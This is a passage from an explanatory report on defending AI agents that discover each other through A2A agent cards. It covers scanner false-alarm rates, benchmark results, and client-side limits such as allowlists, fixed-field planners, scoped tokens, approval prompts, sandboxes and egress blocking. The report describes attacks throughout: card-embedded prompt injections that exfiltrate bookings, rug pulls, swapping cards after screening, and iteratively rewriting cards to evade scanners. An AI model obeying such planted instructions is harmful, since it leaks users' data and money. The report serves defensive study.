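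### How many alarms would be correct?

Screening with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if bad cards are rare. Suppose a registry screens 10,000 cards, of which 100 are bad and 9,900 are good.

With GPT-5.5's results on the altered cards, the program catches 97 of the bad cards and wrongly flags about 168 good ones, so about 37% of its alarms are correct. With GPT-5.5's results on the cards as found, it catches about 89 bad cards and wrongly flags 495 good ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct.

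The proportion of correct alarms changes a great deal with the share of bad cards:

| Share of cards that are bad | Correct alarms, using the altered-card rates | Correct alarms, using the as-found rates |
|---|---|---|
| 9%, as in the survey | 85% | 64% |
| 1% | 37% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The survey's 9% includes every suspicious card, and many of those may only exaggerate what their agents can do. Only 1 card in 310 (0.3%) was malicious. An operator who cares mainly about theft can therefore expect most alarms to be false.

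The 37% also depends heavily on that single mistake in 60. A second mistake would have doubled the false-positive rate to 3.3% and reduced the share of alarms that are correct to about 23%.

False alarms waste reviewers' time or shut out honest providers. In the as-found example, reviewing all 584 alarms at ten minutes each would take 97 hours. If the registry rejected every flagged card automatically, it would shut out 495 honest providers to stop 89 bad ones. A company that needs only one hotel agent from a long list may not mind losing a few good candidates, but the hotels wrongly rejected would lose business.

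### Other screening tools

Cisco's *A2A Security Scanner* describes an open-source program that screens agent cards much as SECCARD does, using pattern rules, a format check, rules of thumb and an optional language model. The program can also contact a running agent to check, for example, whether it uses encryption and whether its address matches the one on the card. Cisco's *The Rise of Agent Networks* recommends that registries run these checks when an agent registers. An open-source registry from Agentic Community already uses Cisco's scanners and scans every new MCP server before agents can use it. Neither Cisco document gives detection rates for the A2A scanner.

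Researchers have tested related tools, mostly those that screen skills in the ClawHub sense, meaning add-ons that contain written instructions and often code. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The best, Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 benign ones, or 23%. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, flagged 4 benign skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones.

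Agent cards contain text but no programs, so the most relevant results are those for attacks that use only written instructions. Cisco's skill scanner, using fixed rules alone, caught 47% of attacks that relied on code and 19% of those that relied on instructions. AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that uses a language model, caught 99% and 75%. The detection rate of Sentry's full version was only slightly lower for instruction attacks than for code attacks.

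Several other studies also tested Cisco's scanners. *MalSkillBench* tested the skill scanner with and without a language model, as did *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) on a much smaller set of 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested it on skills from sources its researchers had set aside. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's separate MCP scanner on servers that had been tampered with. That study applied only the scanner's pattern rules to the tools' descriptions and input formats, which resemble agent cards more than skills do.

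| Test | Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Skill scanner, no language model | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Skill scanner with a small local model | 85% | 67% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Skill scanner, no language model | 36% | 10% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Skill scanner with GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 37% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Skill scanner, run locally | 2.5% | 1.1% |
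| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | MCP scanner, pattern rules only | 16% | 16% |

The skill scanner's recall ranged from 2.5% to 93%, depending on the examples, whether it used a language model, and how many warnings were required to flag a skill. The MCP scanner flagged good and bad servers at almost the same rate, so its warnings were almost useless for telling them apart. It missed instructions in unfamiliar wording and could not detect changes to a server's code that left the description unchanged.

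Tests that use real malicious examples can still be unreliable. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% when Guo, Jia and colleagues looked only at 703 malicious skills that people had actually published. But two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most of them tried to install malware in the same way. A scanner can score well on such a test by recognising one large campaign, yet may miss the next one. The problem with SECCARD's test on public cards is that it includes only one malicious card.

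Developers' own tests also tend to overstate how well their tools work. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced a scanner called SkillFortify, which caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 benign ones. The paper acknowledges that those benign skills were artificial and that real ones, which often run programs and use the internet, would be a harder test. *MaliciousSkillBench* later compared SkillFortify with two other scanners and found that SkillFortify wrongly flagged far more benign skills than they did. SECCARD's designers did use real cards as their benign examples, but they chose the attack classes and built the malicious cards themselves, and no outside team has published a test of SECCARD.

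Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem either. ClawHub shows verdicts from three, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Two people then labelled 180 skills for the study, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of those labelled as deserving a closer look. These figures describe a pool of 276 skills with complete files, so they may not hold for the whole registry. A majority vote of the scanners wasn't reliable enough to replace human judgement.

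### Working clients and attackers who adapt

SECCARD's tests measured whether a model labeled cards correctly. None included a working client agent, so they didn't measure whether screening stops attacks. A malicious card that gets through may do nothing, because models often ignore planted instructions. But the cards a screening model misses could also be the ones most likely to work on the client's model, especially if both models come from the same company. Testing this would require running attacks like Keysight's on the same client with and without screening, and counting how often the client leaks data.

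The attackers in these tests also never reacted to the checker. A real attacker could run the same commercial model privately and rewrite a card until it passed, or keep submitting new versions to a registry. If each version had an independent 3% chance of slipping through, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of 50 versions did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some defences against other kinds of prompt injection stopped most fixed attacks but let through up to 50% once the attacker could adjust to them. A registry can make this trial and error harder by limiting resubmissions and not explaining exactly why it rejected a card, though that would annoy honest providers.

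A malicious provider may be able to bypass screening because it controls the server that holds the card. It can publish a harmless version for the check and replace it afterwards, or send one version to the registry's scanner and another to everyone else. A card fetched again after the check may differ from the one screened, so the client should keep the exact copy that passed and screen any new version before its model reads it.

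## Limiting what a newly found agent can receive and do

Some bad cards will get past any screening program, and an honest provider can turn dishonest after it has passed. A client agent can still limit the damage by controlling what a provider receives and which actions the provider's text can trigger. Most of these limits work even if nobody identifies the attacker.

Suppose the travel assistant searches for a room in Lisbon and finds two bad agents. One is a city guide whose card contains an instruction to send the booking to an outside address, much as in Keysight's experiment. The other is a hotel agent that does book rooms, but its operator collects more guest details than the booking requires and keeps them. The guest wants two nights at under 150 euros a night, so the booking should cost less than 300 euros.

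### A list of approved agents

The crudest defence is an allowlist of providers whose domains and keys the travel company's staff have checked. Ordinary code drops cards from all other providers before the model reads them, so the city guide's instruction never enters the context window.

Fu, Chen and colleagues warn in *Safeguarding AI Agents* of "rug pull" attacks, in which a trusted provider's server turns malicious after a client has started using it. A list of approved agents does little against the hotel agent if its operator behaved well while the staff were checking. The client can at least notice when an approved card changes, but it has to fetch the card again and compare all of it, not just the version number. The version of the A2A toolkit that Fu and colleagues examined doesn't compare cards or give a warning.

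The main drawback is that the assistant becomes less open to new agents. If it takes two hours to check a hotel, checking a list of 500 takes 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one employee. The assistant also can't book a guesthouse that joined the registry yesterday, even if it has the best room available in Lisbon.

How much else a company can control depends on who runs the other agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations. A company that runs every agent can change any of them. When several companies agree on common rules, each gives up that direct control. On the open internet, there is no central authority, and one approach they consider is to restrict the scope in which an agent operates. The travel company can't change what runs on a hotel's server, so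 it has to put most of its limits in its own systems.

### A planner that reads fields instead of prose

The client agent in Google's sample A2A code pastes providers' descriptions straight into the model's own instructions, as Fu and colleagues show. A safer client puts a form between the card and the model that plans the task. A separate model with no tools reads each card and fills in the form, and ordinary code rejects any value that the form doesn't allow:

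| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Provider | A number that the client assigns |
| Books hotel rooms | Yes or no |
| Cities | Codes from the client's own list |
| When the guest pays | On booking or at the hotel |

The planning model receives only the completed form. The city guide's instruction might cause the form-filling model to write "yes" in the wrong place, but it can't add a step to the plan because no field can hold one. A free-text "notes" field would let such an instruction reach the planning model. The provider's later messages must also be reduced to a form, or an attacker can put the instruction in them.

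The form can't stop an agent from lying. A hotel agent that falsely claims to cover every city will get every city code, and it may win the task. The form also loses useful detail. A guest who needs a step-free shower can't search for one until a developer adds a field for it.

In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model writes a plan as a short program, using only the user's request. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from outside text. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks actions that break a security policy.

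CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday jobs for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. AgentDojo doesn't test agent cards, and the gap might be larger for a client that has to choose among unfamiliar agents, because that choice depends more on outside text.

### Sending only what the task needs

The A2A standard gives developers little help in deciding what to send. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025) reports that an early version of the specification ran for 9,501 words before its one line on data privacy. The specification had no fields for privacy, and that line only advised developers to follow the law and minimise transfers of sensitive data.

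The travel assistant can release the guest's details in stages:

| Stage | What the client sends | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Search | City, dates, number of guests | Name, budget, reason for the trip |
| Booking | Name, an email address for this booking only | Home address, passport number, other travel plans |
| Payment | Permission for one charge | Payment card number |

The hotels don't need to know the budget, because the client can compare their prices itself. A hotel that knows the limit is 150 euros has a reason to quote 149.

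Ordinary code should build each message from the listed fields, because a model writing from the whole conversation may mention that the guest is travelling for medical treatment. If the hotel agent asks for a passport number, the code finds no such field and refers the question to the guest. The same rule would have blocked the questions in Unit 42's session-smuggling demonstration, since a request for market news has no field for the client's instructions or its conversation with the user.

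Some hotels do need a passport number, so the guest will sometimes have to answer an extra question. Releasing data in stages also adds messages and slows the booking.

Sending less reduces the size of a leak more than the chance of one. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a paper on privacy leaks from agents, measures both the share of sensitive items that leak and the share of runs in which at least one item leaks. If the assistant gives the dishonest hotel three of a guest's twelve sensitive details on every booking, only 25% of the items leak, but 100% of the runs still have a leak.

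Payment details should be sent separately from the data that agents handle. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) proposes that users send sensitive data directly to the service provider, without passing it through any agent in between. The guest could type the card number into the hotel's payment page. The number would never enter the assistant's context window, so the city guide's instruction could not make the assistant reveal it.

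Sending a card number directly to a dishonest hotel still gives it to a thief. A payment company that the guest already uses could charge the card without showing the number to the hotel. Guests who get used to payment links from an assistant may also become easier to fool with a fake one, so the client's code should check each link's address before showing it.

### Permission for one booking

A client often uses a token, a string that a server accepts in place of a password, to prove what it is allowed to do. Louck and colleagues propose short-lived tokens that cover a narrow set of actions. For the Lisbon booking, a token might let the chosen hotel make one charge of up to 300 euros in the next five minutes.

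The token's short life protects against a thief who finds it in a server log next week. The dishonest hotel can still use the token immediately, but the 300-euro cap limits how much it can take. The drawback is that an honest provider may respond too slowly. If a guesthouse owner confirms bookings by hand an hour later, the token will have expired, and the client will have to issue another.

The A2A specification explicitly leaves it to developers to define what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY, which offers its own identity system for agents, recommends tying each permission to a task instead of to an agent. A hotel agent that made a booking in May would then have no permission left in June.

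Two draft standards would make stolen credentials less useful. *A2A-Auth* (2026) requires agents to use temporary credentials with an explicit expiry time. *AAuth* (2026) ties each token to a cryptographic key, so a thief can't use a copied token without the key. Under *AAuth*, a server grants permission based on a policy, the user's consent or both.

A narrow token works only if the agent that receives it checks its limits. Fu and colleagues describe an example in which a user's token covers calendars and hotels but not flights. The user plants instructions in a request to the travel assistant, which then asks the flight agent for a booking. If the flight agent assumes somebody earlier in the chain has checked the token, it will book the flight.

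The flight agent may not even be able to identify the person behind a request. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how the cloud data company Eon moved three of its assistant's specialist agents behind A2A. Schifter would choose A2A again, but reports that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person making the request. A provider that can identify only the assistant can't tell one employee from another, so it may give all of them the same access.

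### Approval for payments and commands

Before the assistant pays for a room or runs a command, its software can ask the guest for approval. Palo Alto Networks recommends asking through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the app. Ordinary code should take the payee and the amount from the payment request. If the model writes the question, a provider might trick it into describing a 3,000-euro payment as a routine card check.

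Consent should also come directly from the person whose data would be shared. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* includes one set of instructions that forbids an agent to share data based on forwarded consent. The agent must ask the person and wait for a reply from their authenticated account. A model can ignore such instructions, so developers would do better to enforce the same steps in code.

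Louck and colleagues propose adding a "user consent required" task state to A2A, which would pause a task until a person approves it. The existing "input-required" state only signals that the provider needs more information, which the client's model might supply itself. *Google's A2A Protocol Has Zero Defenses Against Prompt Injection*, a post by the security vendor Grith, lists eight task states in the specification and notes that the proposed one isn't among them.

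A consent state would help honest providers, but in A2A the provider reports the state of the task, so a dishonest hotel agent could skip asking for consent. The client needs its own rule against sending any payment without approval, whatever state the provider reports.

People also stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are harmless. An assistant that makes 40 requests a day makes 14,600 a year, and perhaps one of them matters. Louck and colleagues propose letting a user approve a series of related payments at once, after a strong login such as a password plus a fingerprint. The user could then approve a flight, a hotel and a hire car together. They argue that this would reduce the burden on users, but they didn't measure the effect. The approval should set a separate limit for each company, or a dishonest hotel could take the money meant for the flight.

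Palo Alto Networks also suggests comparing a provider's messages with the user's original request and ending the session if the messages stray too far from it. This check might catch an instruction to buy shares when the user asked for news, because the two have little to do with each other. A question about a passport during a hotel booking would probably pass, because it is much more closely related to the request.

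There is little evidence on how well these proposals work together. The abstract of Louck and colleagues' paper reports that data leaks fell substantially in prompt-injection tests, with little added delay, but it gives no figures. In the 2025 preprint's experiment, one agent extracted information that another had been instructed to keep private. This result supports keeping secrets away from agents, but it doesn't show how much the proposed changes to A2A would help.

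### Isolated code and blocked connections

A hotel-booking assistant probably doesn't need to run code, so the safest choice is to remove its code-execution tool. An assistant that does need to run code can run each program in an isolated environment, or sandbox, with no saved passwords or private files, and delete the sandbox afterwards. A command from a poisoned card could then damage only what the client had put in the sandbox. Sandboxing adds some delay at the start of each task and gives developers more work, because they have to decide which files each program can access.

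The client's network can also block all outgoing connections except those to a few listed addresses. For the Lisbon booking, these might be the registry, the chosen hotel and the payment company. Even if the city guide's card got past the list of approved agents and changed the plan, the client couldn't send the booking to the outside address.

In 95% of the successful attacks measured in *Silent Egress* (2026), the sensitive data left only through network requests and the final reply to the user looked harmless, so checking the assistant's replies isn't enough. Some attacks split the data across several requests. They leaked much less per request and succeeded less often overall, but a filter that looks for a complete payment card number could miss the pieces. Blocking requests by destination works regardless of what they contain.

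The model must not control the list of allowed sites. If the client automatically allows connections to any provider the model chooses, the dishonest hotel gets onto the list by being chosen for the task. An allowed site can also be used to pass data on. For example, an email service may let anyone send a message to anyone.

Blocking connections makes an assistant less useful, because it can't open hotel reviews or follow links to unfamiliar sites. To keep web access, a developer can split the work between two programs. One searches the web without the guest's details, and the other has the details but can't reach the web. They exchange only fixed fields, such as a hotel's number and its price.

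The table applies these defences to the two bad agents:

| Step in the attack | Defence that stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the city guide's card | Approved list | An intruder takes over an approved guide |
| The card adds a step to the plan | Fixed fields | False claims still affect the choice of provider |
| The client sends the booking to an outside address | Blocked connections | An allowed site passes the data on |
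| The card gets the client to run a command | Isolation | The program reads whatever files the client put there |
| The hotel agent asks for a passport number | Fixed list of data to send | The guest supplies it anyway |
| The hotel charges 3,000 euros | Capped token and approval | The hotel overcharges within the cap |
| The hotel sells the guest's name | None, once the hotel has the name | A contract may allow a claim afterwards |

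### A test of NVIDIA's guardrails

A general-purpose filter would be much easier to install than all these separate limits. Li and colleagues tested one, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, against four of the six attacks in A2ASecBench: task flooding, which starts many tasks that wait for input that never comes; task loops, which make agents refine each other's results endlessly; request forgery; and script injection. They didn't test it against spoofing or capability cloaking, so the results don't show whether the filter helps with discovery.

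All four attacks had succeeded every time without the filter. With it, they still succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | Travel | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script injection | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Task flooding | 91% | 85% | 90% |
| Task loops | 66% | 73% | 70% |
| Request forgery | 37% | 23% | 48% |

Request forgery fell the most. Li and colleagues attribute this to obvious patterns in the requests, such as addresses inside a private network. They suggest instructing the host agent to reject such addresses, but a check in ordinary code would be more reliable because a model may not follow the instruction.

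Task flooding is harder for a filter to spot because each request can look normal on its own. Li and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of unfinished tasks each caller can have. With a limit of five, one account could send 1,000 requests and still have only five unfinished tasks at a time. An attacker with 200 accounts could have 1,000, so the provider would also need an overall limit or some control over who can open an account. For task loops, Li and colleagues recommend a maximum depth and a check for circular dependencies.

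The script-injection result may make the filter look worse than it is. Li and colleagues placed it between the user and the host agent, but their benchmark counts an attack as successful once the harmful file reaches the client agent. If they used the same rule here, the attack would have counted as successful before the filter could inspect the file on its way back to the user. The filter could then have prevented that only by blocking the user's original, ordinary request for a document.

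Li and colleagues don't report how many legitimate requests the filter blocked, so it is unclear how much it hinders ordinary users. They also didn't test a system with their recommended limits in place.
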